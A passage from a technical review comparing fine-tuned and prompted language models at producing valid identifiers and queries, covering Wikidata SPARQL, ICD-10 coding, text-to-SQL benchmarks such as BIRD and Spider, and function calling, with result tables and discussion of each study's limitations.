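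The combined system first runs WikiSP's query on Wikidata. If the query returns nothing, or the user rejects the result, the system shows GPT-3's answer and labels it as a guess. The researchers calculate that 75.6% of questions get a correct answer from Wikidata, 15.2% a correct guess, 5.5% an incomplete guess and 3.7% a wrong guess. So "hallucinate less" describes the effect of replacing free-form answers with database results and labelled guesses.

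The calculation assumes that users reject every wrong result. In one example, the user wanted to know where the film *A Bronx Tale* is set, but WikiSP looked up where it was shot, which is valid but wrong output. The system shows which property it used, but the user still has to notice that it is the wrong one.

WikiSP did much worse on QALD-7, a set of more complex questions written by hand. Although the training data included 100 QALD-7 questions, WikiSP answered only 19 of the 50 test questions (38%) exactly. Most test queries combined several properties, while the training questions were much simpler. GPT-3 gave complete answers to 62% of the same questions from memory.

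### Recalling numbers and looking them up

Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025) later tested memory for identifiers directly in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA in three ways. One version wrote identifiers from memory. Another received search results in its prompt, with the names and identifiers of items that resembled the question. The third wrote a name and short description for each item, such as "Albert Einstein, German-born theoretical physicist", and software then replaced each with the identifier of the closest match. They also prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to do the same three tasks, giving it 25 examples each time.

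They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × (correct answers returned) / (answers returned + answers in the correct set)

If a question has four correct answers and a query returns those four plus two wrong ones, F1 is 8/10, or 80 on the scale used here. The table shows results on two sets of questions. In the set with unseen identifiers, every query needs at least one identifier absent from the training data. QALD-10 is a smaller set of harder questions.

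| Model | Source of identifiers | Queries with an invented identifier (unseen set) | F1 (unseen set) | F1 (QALD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Memory | 91.0% | 22 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Search before writing | 7.7% | 82 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Lookup after writing | 0% | 84 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Memory | 85.9% | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Search before writing | 3.5% | 54 | 47 |
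| GPT-4o, prompted | Lookup after writing | 0% | 69 | 51 |

Fine-tuning on 24,000 pairs didn't enable Llama to recall identifiers. Even on the ordinary test set, where many identifiers had appeared in training, 89.8% of its queries contained an invented identifier. In earlier experiments, learning random place identifiers did little harm to other knowledge, but these results show how hard such identifiers can be to learn.

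Repetition can teach a model the item numbers in its training data, but not how to work out others. The much smaller T5-Small, which the researchers trained for 150 epochs, did memorise some item numbers. It got every item number right in 43% of the ordinary test queries, but in only 3% of those with unseen identifiers.

The 0% rate is less impressive than it looks, because the lookup software can return only identifiers from its list. Sharma and colleagues built that list from their own dataset, which needs about 27,000 identifiers, and counted any identifier outside the list as invented. Wikidata has over 120 million items and numbers them roughly in order, so many of the "invented" identifiers probably belong to real but irrelevant items. The lookup would also be harder on the full database. When the researchers made the item list nine times longer, the share of correct queries fell by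 about 4%.

Lookup can also support refusals. The researchers removed some items from the list and set the software to decline a question if the closest match wasn't close enough. A stricter threshold produced more correct refusals but fewer correct answers to questions the remaining list could support.

With the same lookup, the fine-tuned model did much better than GPT-4o on the unseen identifiers but worse on QALD-10. The questions with unseen identifiers came from the same collection as the training data, whose queries follow a limited number of templates that Llama had learned. QALD-10 requires more varied queries and has only 412 training questions.

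### Prompted agents on harder questions

Correct identifiers don't help if a query has the wrong structure. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) discusses the question of who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. Wikidata has a single item for the office "governor of Ohio", so looking up "governor" and "Ohio" separately doesn't work. The start and end dates are attached to the statement that a person held the office, and the end date may be missing. A model that writes the whole query at once has to know all this beforehand.

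A prompted agent can find out by exploring, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In *SPINACH*, Liu, Semnani and colleagues (2024) built an agent on an unmodified GPT-4o. It can search for a name, open an item's page, see examples of a property or run a query. They tested it on 165 questions from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help. The correct queries for these questions average about nine clauses, compared with fewer than three for the questions that WikiSP was built for.

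WikiSP answered two of the forum questions exactly (1.2%), even though the researchers supplied the correct items. GPT-4o did no better when it had to write a query in one attempt (0.6%). As an agent, GPT-4o answered 27 questions exactly (16.4%), with an F1 of 45.3 compared with 7.1 for WikiSP. On a separate set of forum questions, removing the agent's ability to search for identifiers cut its exact answers from 21.4% to 4.6%.

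The agent also did better on QALD-7, where it got 62.2% of answers exactly right, compared with 38% for WikiSP. But WikiSP did better on test questions like those it had trained on, scoring 65.5% to the agent's 59.9%.

GPT-4o is much stronger than the 2023 LLaMA behind WikiSP, so a newer fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to write queries with names as placeholders, which software then fills one at a time. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the software finds several items called "Pulp Fiction", and the model picks the film. The software then looks up that film's properties in Wikidata and searches only those for "director". If nothing fits, it goes back and tries another item. Like constrained decoding over a list of packages, this method allows only real identifiers, but its list also changes with the question.

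The table compares this model with two versions of Walter and Bast's prompted agent. The Qwen model is from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025.

| Test questions | Training data for the fine-tuned model | F1, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | F1, agent with Qwen2.5 72B | F1, agent with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSP's question set | About 2,400 similar questions | 80.4 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| QALD-7 | 100 similar questions | 45.3 | 70.5 | 76.4 |
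| QALD-10 | 412 similar questions | 38.9 | 60.0 | 71.9 |
| SPINACH forum questions | A large set of other Wikidata queries | 33.9 | 28.9 | 43.9 |

The fine-tuned model performed best only where it had trained on thousands of similar questions. It took 4 to 15 seconds per question, compared with 17 to 45 for the agent with GPT-4.1, and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

The model's main weakness was the structure of its queries. When the researchers supplied the correct structure, with names still in place of identifiers, its F1 on QALD-10 rose from 39.6 to 86.9. Better identifier lookup could therefore have recovered only a small part of the missing score.

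### More varied training queries

The large training set in the last row of the table came from queries that people sent to Wikidata in 2017 and 2018. For *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026), Walter and Bast had a language model repair each query and write questions to go with it. They kept the pairs whose queries parsed, ran and returned at least one result, which left about 335,000.

Their 7-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 29.4 on the SPINACH questions after training on an early version of this data, compared with 4.1 after training on all the older Wikidata sets combined. A random sample of 10,000 pairs was enough to reach 30.0, so the variety of the queries probably mattered more than their number. Training on a later version raised F1 to 63.4 on QALD-7 and 53.8 on QALD-10, without any training questions from either set. The agent with GPT-4.1 still did better on both.

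The new data lowered the model's score on some older tests. On WikiSP's question set, F1 fell from 78.2 to 54.5. But when GPT-4.1 mini compared the two models' queries on that set without seeing the correct answers, it chose the lower-scoring model's queries 51% of the time and the other's 33%. Walter and Bast conclude that scores on such tests partly reflect how well a model has learned the dataset's conventions.

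One of WikiSP's "errors" shows how this can happen. For the question "Where did Patrick Henry live?", the reference query looks up his place of birth, because Wikidata listed no residence for him. WikiSP's query looked up his residence, which is closer to what the user wanted, and scored zero. A model that had learned this pattern from the dataset would have scored full marks. Some of fine-tuned models' lead on familiar question sets may therefore come from learning such patterns.

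The results for agents depend heavily on the underlying model. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) ran the SPINACH agent with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, and its F1 on the forum questions was only 17.0. Zhang and Tsuda's own agent, which hides properties that don't suit the type of item (such as a property meant for people when the item is a novel), reached 20.6. Both are below the 33.9 of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, although the scoring differed slightly. Zhang and Tsuda also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut the model's reasoning short. None of these comparisons includes a prompted model from 2026, and a stronger model would probably explore the database more effectively.

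### Memorising the ICD-10 table

Hospitals use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for billing and statistics. For example, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. These codes are less arbitrary than Wikidata's numbers because their first three characters give a category. Every code beginning with E11 concerns type 2 diabetes. The list is also closed, and the American version has about 74,000 codes, few enough to train a model on all of them.

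Hou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 74,260 pairs of codes and official descriptions in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (*npj Health Systems*, 2025). Given a description, GPT-4o mini produced the exact code 3.35% of the time before fine-tuning and 97.48% afterwards. Three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, went from under 1% to about 98.8%.

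The test used the same descriptions as the training, so these figures measure only memory. A lookup table would have scored 100%. To test more than memory, the researchers tried the models on variations of the official descriptions, which a language model had generated, and tested the Llama models on hospital discharge summaries as well. They then trained two of the models further on examples of each variation, and also trained one of these two, the smallest Llama model, on discharge summaries.

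| Input | Llama 1B, trained on the table | Llama 8B, trained on the table | Llama 1B, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with words reordered | 36.2% | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Description with typing errors | 58.4% | 69.1% | 94.2% |
| Description with abbreviations | 93.8% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| One diagnosis within a sentence | 49.5% | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| Two to five diagnoses together | 3.9% | 5.2% | 98.0% |
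| Discharge summary | 0% | 0.01% | 69.2% |

The smallest model memorised the table as well as the largest, but was much worse at recognising descriptions with reordered words. A larger model has learned more about how language works, which helps it match a new wording to a known entry.

The low scores on inputs with several diagnoses have a different cause. In the printed example, the input is two official descriptions side by side, and the model would probably have coded each correctly alone. Every training output had contained exactly one code, so the models had apparently learned to stop after the first, much as the models trained on lists of packages became worse at writing programs. Further training with several codes per output fixed the problem.

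The researchers used generated variations of some codes in the further training and of different codes in the test. The improvement therefore carried over to new wordings of other codes, though the models had already seen all those codes in the table.

### From a description to a clinical note

Training on the table didn't help with real notes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the right code for 2.36% of the discharge summaries before fine-tuning and for 0.01% afterwards. Its training examples were single short descriptions, while a discharge summary can run to hundreds of words about symptoms, test results, past illnesses and medicines.

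To code such a note, a model has to decide which conditions the patient has, whether each is current, and how specific a diagnosis the evidence supports. It must also apply the coding rules before it looks up a code in the table. In one note, "history of cervical cancer" referred to a cancer that had been treated and had not returned, but the model coded it as current. In another case, the model gave separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, although the rules require the combined code I12.9. The table contains every code involved in these mistakes, but no instructions for choosing between them.

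Training on 10,000 discharge summaries taught the model some of this. On 2,211 other summaries, its first code was exactly right 69.2% of the time and in the right category 87.2% of the time. When Hou and colleagues counted up to four codes per note, 64.3% were exactly right. Real notes often need more than four, and the one printed in the paper has eleven. The test also covered only patients admitted mainly for diseases of the circulatory system. Because the researchers didn't train a model on the summaries alone, it's unclear whether memorising the table first made any difference.

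They also examined 535 incorrect codes from 200 notes. For 42% of them, nothing in the note supported the code. For example, a code was for tobacco dependence when the note never mentioned smoking. Such a code counts as a hallucination even though it is on the official list, so limiting the decoder to real codes wouldn't prevent it.

### Choosing from retrieved codes

Prompted models also do poorly when they have to recall codes. *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* reports a test of GPT-4 on converting 1,272 codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10 to the older ICD-9. With the best prompt, which included each code's description, GPT-4 got 48.6% of the codes exactly right and 84.3% right in the first three digits. Like the fine-tuned model, it got the category right much more often than the exact code.

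Retrieval turns this into a choice between options. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) tested 33 language models, without fine-tuning, on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. For each expression, a search engine found similar entries among 73,563 labelled concepts, and the models chose a code from the results. F1 was above 80 for 28 models and above 85 for ten, with GPT-4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best.

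These results resemble the tests with reworded descriptions more than the test with discharge summaries, because each input was a short expression. The codes also came from a classification for family doctors that has several hundred codes, far fewer than ICD-10. As with package names, though, updating an index is easier than retraining a model.

Fine-tuning has a practical advantage when patient data must stay on site. The licence for the discharge summaries barred Hou and colleagues from sending them to an outside service such as GPT-4o mini, but their 1-billion-parameter model could run on local hardware. In the Portuguese test, models with fewer than 3 billion parameters struggled with the output format and long inputs when they were only prompted.

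None of these studies gave the same clinical notes to a fine-tuned model and to a prompted model with retrieval, so it's unclear which would code them better. The Wikidata results suggest combining fine-tuning with retrieval, by training a model to write each diagnosis in words and then searching for its code. Puts, Zegers and colleagues (2025) designed a similar pilot system in *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*. A small language model, RoBERTa, extracts the medical terms from the text, and GPT-4 then selects codes by their descriptions.

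## SQL queries on unseen databases

Wikidata has far too many identifiers to fit in a prompt, but many ordinary databases are small enough to list every table and column beside the user's question. This lets a model write queries for a database it has never encountered. Fine-tuning has made small models much better at this. The gain shrinks or disappears when the model already writes SQL well, when the new queries have a different structure from the training queries, or when the database or the wording of the questions changes in ways the training data didn't cover.

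### Invented columns and wrong joins

The two standard benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, test models on databases that don't appear in the training data. Spider is older and simpler. BIRD has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases, according to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSchema*, use a BIRD question that asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of patients whose albumin level is below 3.5. The schema has a `Patient` table and a `Laboratory` table, which stores albumin in a column named `ALB`. With its abbreviated table names written out, the correct query is:

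```
SELECT DISTINCT Patient.ID, Patient.SEX, Patient.Diagnosis
FROM Patient
INNER JOIN Laboratory ON Patient.ID = Laboratory.ID
WHERE Laboratory.ALB < 3.5
```

The join matches each laboratory result to its patient. If a model writes `Laboratory.Albumin` in the last line, it has invented a column. The database rejects the query and reports that no such column exists.

Suppose the database also has an `Appointment` table, and the model adds a second join, `INNER JOIN Appointment ON Patient.ID = Appointment.ID`. The output is valid, because every name is real and the query runs, but it is wrong. An inner join keeps only the patients who appear in both tables, so patients with no appointment disappear from the list without an error.

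The usual measure, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. It counts both errors as failures without distinguishing them, and it can miss the second. If every patient with low albumin happens to have an appointment, the unnecessary join does not change the result and the query is scored as correct.

### What the database's error messages add

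*LitE-SQL* (Piao, Lee and Park, 2025) measured the effect of each part of a small text-to-SQL system that uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024. For each question, a separate search model picks the 25 columns that seem most relevant. The training prompts listed the columns that the correct query needed and filled the remaining places with random ones, so that Qwen2.5-Coder would learn to ignore irrelevant columns.

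| Version | Execution accuracy, BIRD | Execution accuracy, Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full schema in prompt | 39.3% | 61.6% |
| Search for relevant columns added | 43.2% | 64.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning added | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Execution feedback added | 60.6% | 84.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. The last stage applies a form of reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model. The model writes several queries for each training question, software runs them, and training makes the successful queries more likely relative to the failed ones. Some training inputs also include a failed query and its error message, which teaches the model to repair its own output. When a query written for a user fails, the system sends the model the error message and asks it to try again, until a query runs or the system reaches a limit.

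This stage added 2.4 percentage points on BIRD and 0.8 on Spider. Invented columns, previously the most common cause of failed queries, became much rarer, and invented tables almost vanished in the larger models. Most of the benefit came from the first correction. But the system cannot correct the unnecessary join to `Appointment`, because the database runs that query without an error. Piao and colleagues list queries that run but return the wrong answer as a remaining limitation.

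The paper's headline score on BIRD is 72.1%, but that test supplied the correct columns, which a real user can't do. The system scored 60.6% when a search model had to find the columns, and that model found every necessary column for only 87% of the questions. At 60.6%, the system beats most of the GPT-4 systems in the paper's comparison, which scored between 51% and 63%. It scores lower than prompted systems built on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which scored between 67% and 73%.

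Fine-tuning may not improve a stronger model. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning two 2025 Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, on Spider data. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.5% for one and rose from 73.0% to 73.8% for the other. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting, but changes this small could be due to chance.

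### Errors that recur and errors that emerge

A long query can go wrong in several places, and the final result doesn't show where the first error occurred. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) tracked errors as queries grew. They used a program to break the correct query in each of 500 BIRD examples into a series of shorter queries that still run. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for every step, giving 1,384 question-query pairs. Five prompted models from 2023 to 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, then answered all the questions.

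For the albumin query, an early step might list the ID, sex and diagnosis of every patient, and a later one might add the laboratory results. Suppose a model writes `Patient.Gender` in the early query and again in the final one. Moore and colleagues call this a recurrent error. If the model gets the early query right but adds `LIMIT 10` to the final one, cutting off the list after ten patients, the error is emergent. They calculated two probabilities for each type of error:

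recurrence = P(error type in final query | same type in an earlier step)

emergence = P(error type in final query | not in any earlier step)

Most types of error were more likely to recur than to appear for the first time in the final query. Of the two most common types, errors in table and column names had a relatively high recurrence rate, while unrequested clauses, such as `LIMIT` or `GROUP BY`, recurred less and were comparatively likely to first appear in the final query. A system might therefore benefit from checking names early and the overall structure at the end, though Moore and colleagues tested neither.

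When the models could see their earlier questions and answers, emergent errors generally became less likely and recurrent ones more likely, perhaps because the models copied their mistakes along with their correct work. Average execution accuracy barely changed, at 38.3% without the history and 37.6% with it.

The labels are rough. A model that invents one column early and a different one later counts as having a recurrent error, so a high rate of recurrent errors may only mean that some schemas are confusing throughout. The rules compare each query with a single reference, so they can flag harmless differences. They also count some wildcards and quotation marks as schema errors, along with invented names. Because none of the five models had extra training for this task, the study can't show which kind of error fine-tuning removes.

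### Matching the training queries to the target

Fine-tuning can also introduce errors by teaching patterns that suit the training queries but not the new ones. In *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can predict this before training. They hypothesized that fine-tuning helps if the training queries resemble the target queries more closely than the model's own output already does.

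To compare queries from different databases, the researchers remove the table names, column names and values. The albumin query becomes roughly the template `SELECT DISTINCT FROM INNER JOIN ON = WHERE <`. Complete templates are often too specific to compare, since only 32% of the templates in BIRD's test queries also occur in its training queries. The researchers therefore break each template into overlapping sequences of up to 15 tokens and count how often each sequence occurs.

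They then compare two sets of queries with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(i) and Q(i) are the frequencies of sequence i in the two sets, then:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

alignment = exp(−D / c)

Identical sets have a divergence of 0 and an alignment of 1. With the chosen constant c, the alignment can't fall below about 0.37, so a score of 0.42 is very low. The table gives some of the scores. Gretel is a large synthetic dataset with 100,000 training examples.

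| Source of queries | Alignment with BIRD test queries | Alignment with Gretel test queries |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD training data | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gretel training data | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama 7B before fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B before fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The alignment ratio is the training data's alignment with the target divided by the model's alignment with the target. For CodeLlama, with BIRD as both the training data and the target, the ratio is 0.74 / 0.49, or about 1.5, so training should help. If the target is Gretel instead, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.68, or about 0.6, and training on BIRD may do harm.

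The ratio predicted the change in accuracy moderately well for older models, with a correlation of 0.62 for the CodeLlama models and 0.54 for the Qwen2 models. Judging by the published p-values, these figures rest on only about 12 and 15 combinations of model and dataset. The abstract's description of alignment as a "strong predictor" is therefore generous. For the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models, the correlation was 0.03, but their accuracy changed by less than 1% whatever the training data, so there was almost no change to predict.

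With only two queries from each BIRD database, or 1% of the Gretel test set, the method gave mostly the same results as with the full data. A team with a small sample of correct queries from its users could therefore compare several training sets before training a model on any of them.

Prompting barely changed the structure of the models' queries. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average alignment of unmodified models from 0.61 to 0.63 at most. Those examples were the same for every question, unlike the 20 that helped GPT-4 so much on Microsoft's workflows, which were similar to the task at hand.

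### New habits after fine-tuning

To study what goes wrong, Rafiei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on BIRD and picked out the Gretel questions that each answered correctly before training but incorrectly afterwards. The table shows how often certain patterns appeared in the queries for those questions.

| Pattern | Qwen2 7B, before → after | CodeLlama 7B, before → after | Occurrences in BIRD training data |
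|---|---|---|---|
| A column followed by a total, as in `region, SUM(amount)` | 129 → 13 | 120 → 72 | 35 |
| A total on its own, as in `SUM(amount)` | 63 → 209 | 55 → 95 | 1,168 |
| `COUNT(*)` | 109 → 49 | 141 → 0 | 371 |
| `COUNT` of a named column | 75 → 119 | 61 → 242 | 2,861 |
| `CASE WHEN` conditions | 8 → 40 | 4 → 33 | 776 |
| Subqueries | 19 → 69 | 70 → 65 | 723 |
| `UNION` of two queries | 2 → 23 | 1 → 9 | 22 |

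A fine-tuned model asked for the total investment in each region may write a query that returns a single overall total, or totals without the region names. It may also undercount rows by using `COUNT` on a column, which skips rows where that column is empty, instead of `COUNT(*)`, which counts every row. These queries can all run without an error message.

Most of the changes match the training data. BIRD queries rarely put a column before a total, and after training, Qwen2 largely stopped doing this and CodeLlama did it less often. On these questions, the patterns that training made less likely were often the right ones. The rise in `UNION` is an exception, because BIRD hardly uses it. The counts exaggerate how much the models' queries changed overall, because they cover only questions on which fine-tuning did harm.

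### Reworded questions

Even new wording, the mildest kind of unseen input, can make a fine-tuned model fail completely. *GLARE* (2026) describes a system that turns questions about explanations of machine-learning models into SQL. Its developers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, and tested it on 300 questions that differed from the training data.

Almost all of the resulting queries (99.3%) parsed and ran. The model handled some changes of wording well, getting 90% of questions with nested clauses right. But it got only 12% of informally worded questions right, and none of those with double negatives or comparisons. The training queries covered the SQL these questions needed, so the model had apparently learned to connect that SQL with particular phrases.

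On 118 questions that called for SQL constructs absent from the training data, the fine-tuned model wrote queries that matched the reference exactly 19.5% of the time. It matched the reference on every question that needed several filters in a row, since it could build those queries from familiar parts. Exact matching may have rejected some correct queries. Without results for the original Gemma model, it's also unclear whether fine-tuning caused the failures or just didn't fix them.

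General-purpose models are also sensitive to wording. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) measures how far accuracy falls when a program rewrites benchmark questions. The program generates each new question from the correct query and the schema, so the rewording shouldn't change which columns the question refers to. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, and smaller models lost relatively more. The survey recommends adding these paraphrases to the training data.

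One possible reason for these drops is that models have seen the benchmark questions during pretraining. *SPENCE* (2026) tests for this by ranking paraphrases by how much their grammar differs from the original. Accuracy declined as the differences grew, as we would expect if models had partly memorized the original wording. But some paraphrases change the question. One original question is about "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, while the printed paraphrases are about schools in general. A model that answers such a paraphrase correctly will score zero if the count differs from the count for the original question.

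### Renamed columns and rearranged tables

Databases change too, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by keeping BIRD's questions and altering its schemas. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on BIRD's original training data and the other on the same questions paired with altered schemas and corrected queries. The table compares the two versions of Code Llama 7B with GPT-4 from 2023, which they prompted without fine-tuning.

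| Schema in the test | Code Llama, original training data | Code Llama, altered schemas added | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Tables renamed | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Irrelevant tables added | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Tables split | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| Columns split | 41% | 62% | 46% |

Renaming did little harm because the prompt contained the new names and the model had learned to read names from the schema, as ServiceNow's model did in unfamiliar deployments. Extra tables did far more harm, lowering the accuracy of the four ordinary fine-tuned models by 18 to 20 points. Their original training prompts had included only the tables each query needed, so the models had learned to join every table they were given. A query about albumin could therefore end up with an unnecessary join to `Appointment`.

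Adding irrelevant tables to the training prompts fixed most of this problem, but it made the model worse at choosing the right tables after other schema changes. Training on the full range of altered schemas worked better. It raised Code Llama's accuracy from 40% to 58% on schemas with extra tables and lowered it by a point or two on the unchanged and renamed schemas. The gain on split columns is less certain because that test had only 37 questions.

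Execution accuracy may overstate the fine-tuned models' lead over GPT-4. When people judged 200 queries on the unchanged schemas, they accepted 62% of GPT-4's and 65% of those from Code Llama with its original training, a gap of 3 points compared with 11 in the table. As with Wikidata, a model trained on a benchmark may learn conventions that raise its score but that users don't need. With extra tables, they accepted 56% of GPT-4's queries and 46% of Code Llama's. Training on altered schemas raised Code Llama's acceptance rate to 62%.

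Zhang and colleagues also tried teaching Code Llama to say when a schema lacks the information needed to answer a question. They removed tables or columns that the correct query needed and used a refusal as the training answer. The model then refused about 84% of questions with missing tables or columns, but it also refused about 8% of the answerable questions on unchanged schemas.

Prompted models have trouble with rearranged databases as well. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same social-media data in ten ways. For example, one design keeps all accounts in a single table, while another has separate tables for streamers and subscribers. The correct answer to each question was the same in every design, but four leading models often wrote queries that returned very different answers. Describing the underlying design to the models helped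 only somewhat.

### Recent results on BIRD and Spider 2.0

Small models with further training remain competitive on BIRD, though the best ones use more than supervised fine-tuning. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a family of models rewarded during training for queries that return the right result, scored 71.8%, according to the survey *LLM and Agent-Driven Data Analysis* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025). Snowflake, the data company that developed the models, reported that the 32-billion-parameter version ranked first among open and proprietary models on BIRD at its release. Data engineers and database students scored 93% on the benchmark.

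Spider 2.0 is closer to the conditions inside a large company. Its databases often have more than a thousand columns, compared with an average of about 73 in BIRD. Listing them all makes the prompt very long, and the relevant ones are harder to find.

Prompted systems have improved quickly on this benchmark. An early agent built on a leading reasoning model solved 21.3% of the tasks (Wu, 2026, *Never the Number*). By May 2026, the top score was 96.7%, according to Kanchinadam and colleagues. Individual models do much worse without a specialised system around them. On the Lite version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini 26.7%, according to Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* table. Interfaze sells AI models, and its own ranks first in the table at 52.9%.

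These scores aren't directly comparable. Spider 2.0 has several versions, and XLANG Lab, which runs it, also lets developers supply the correct tables if they disclose it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* found errors in the reference answers for more than half of the examples in two such benchmarks, so small differences in scores are meaningless. The scores also don't show how a small model fine-tuned on BIRD would handle a thousand columns.

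Real users often ask unclear questions and then follow up on them. On *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around such exchanges, GPT-5 completed only 9% of the tasks in one form of interaction and 17% in the other.

### A fine-tuned model that its developers never deployed

Even a highly accurate system may be unsuitable if users can't tell which answers are wrong. Wu concluded this after leading a project at Apple between 2021 and 2024 that let business staff query sales and inventory data. The main system used rules to match each request to one of a fixed set of question templates. It then restated the question in plain language and asked the user to confirm it, after which ordinary software built the SQL. If no template fitted, the system declined to answer and suggested questions it could handle.

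The rule-based system ran for about two years and accumulated tens of thousands of question-query pairs. Wu's team fine-tuned a language model on these pairs to write SQL directly. Changes to the data helped more than changes to the model. The team shortened the target queries, added noise to the questions to imitate messy input, and included more of the questions that users asked most often.

They also standardised the trigger words, the terms that indicate which data a user wants. This made the output more consistent but made the model worse at handling paraphrases. If every training question about sales uses the word "sales", for instance, the model gets a reliable cue but no practice with questions like "How many phones did we shift last week?" The same trade-off may explain why the model in *GLARE* did so badly with informal questions.

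The fine-tuned model became usable for common types of question, but its wrong answers looked no different from its right ones. In Wu's example, a user asks for sales at two classes of store, and some stores belong to both. Adding the two totals counts those stores twice. The rule-based system has no template for the combined request, so it asks the user to choose one class. A model that writes SQL directly can produce a query that runs and returns a plausible total, and a manager who doesn't read SQL has no reason to doubt it.

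For this reason the team never deployed the fine-tuned model, even as a backup for questions that the rules couldn't handle. Wu publishes no accuracy figures, so readers can't judge how often the model was wrong or how much worse it became at handling paraphrased questions. The team eventually began replacing the rules with a prompted model that looks up store names and dates with separate tools before it writes a query. That model can also give fluent wrong answers, and it is slower and less predictable than the rules. But it records each lookup, so someone investigating a suspicious number can start there.

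## Function calls to unfamiliar tools

Apple's newer system looks up store names and dates through function calling, which is how language models usually operate other software. The prompt lists the available functions, and the model chooses one and fills in its arguments, or declines if none fits. Fine-tuning has made small models much better at choosing functions and filling in arguments, even for functions they never saw in training, but it can also make them call a function when none fits.

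A prompt might describe one of the weather functions like this:

```
name:        TodaysForecast
description: Get the weather forecast for today
parameters:  location (required), units (optional)
```

If the user asks for today's forecast in Seattle, the model should write `TodaysForecast(location: "Seattle")`, and software then runs the call. The model can copy the function's name from the prompt, so it is unlikely to invent one. It can still pick the wrong function or supply a city the user didn't mention. If the user wants last month's rainfall and the prompt lists only forecast functions, any call is a mistake.

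### Gorilla

Early systems couldn't always rely on such a list, because thousands of functions wouldn't fit in a prompt. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model the functions themselves. They collected 1,645 calls that each load a machine-learning model from one of three public collections. They had GPT-4 write ten requests for each call from its documentation, with instructions not to give away the name. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the pairs of requests and calls.

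To detect invented calls, a parser first turns the generated code into a syntax tree. In the tree for `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, separate branches hold the function, the repository and the model. A program then looks for the same combination in the database, ignoring optional arguments such as `pretrained`. The call counts as invented if nothing matches, and as an ordinary error (valid but wrong output) if it matches the wrong entry.

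| Model | Documentation in the prompt | Invented, Torch Hub | Correct, Torch Hub | Invented, TensorFlow Hub | Correct, TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 36.6% | 38.7% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 18.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 41.8% |
| Gorilla | None | 7.0% | 59.1% | 5.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 | Correct page | 0.5% | 66.1% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct page | 1.6% | 66.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% |
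| Gorilla, trained with documentation | Correct page | 0% | 67.2% | 1.9% | 94.2% |

Without documentation in the prompt, the fine-tuned model Gorilla invented far fewer calls than the prompted models, which were from 2022 and 2023. But the researchers split the data by request-call pair, not by function. With ten requests per function, nearly every function in the test must also have appeared in training, so the test mostly measured whether Gorilla could recall familiar functions when requests were worded differently. When the prompt included the right page of documentation, GPT-3.5 did about as well as Gorilla.

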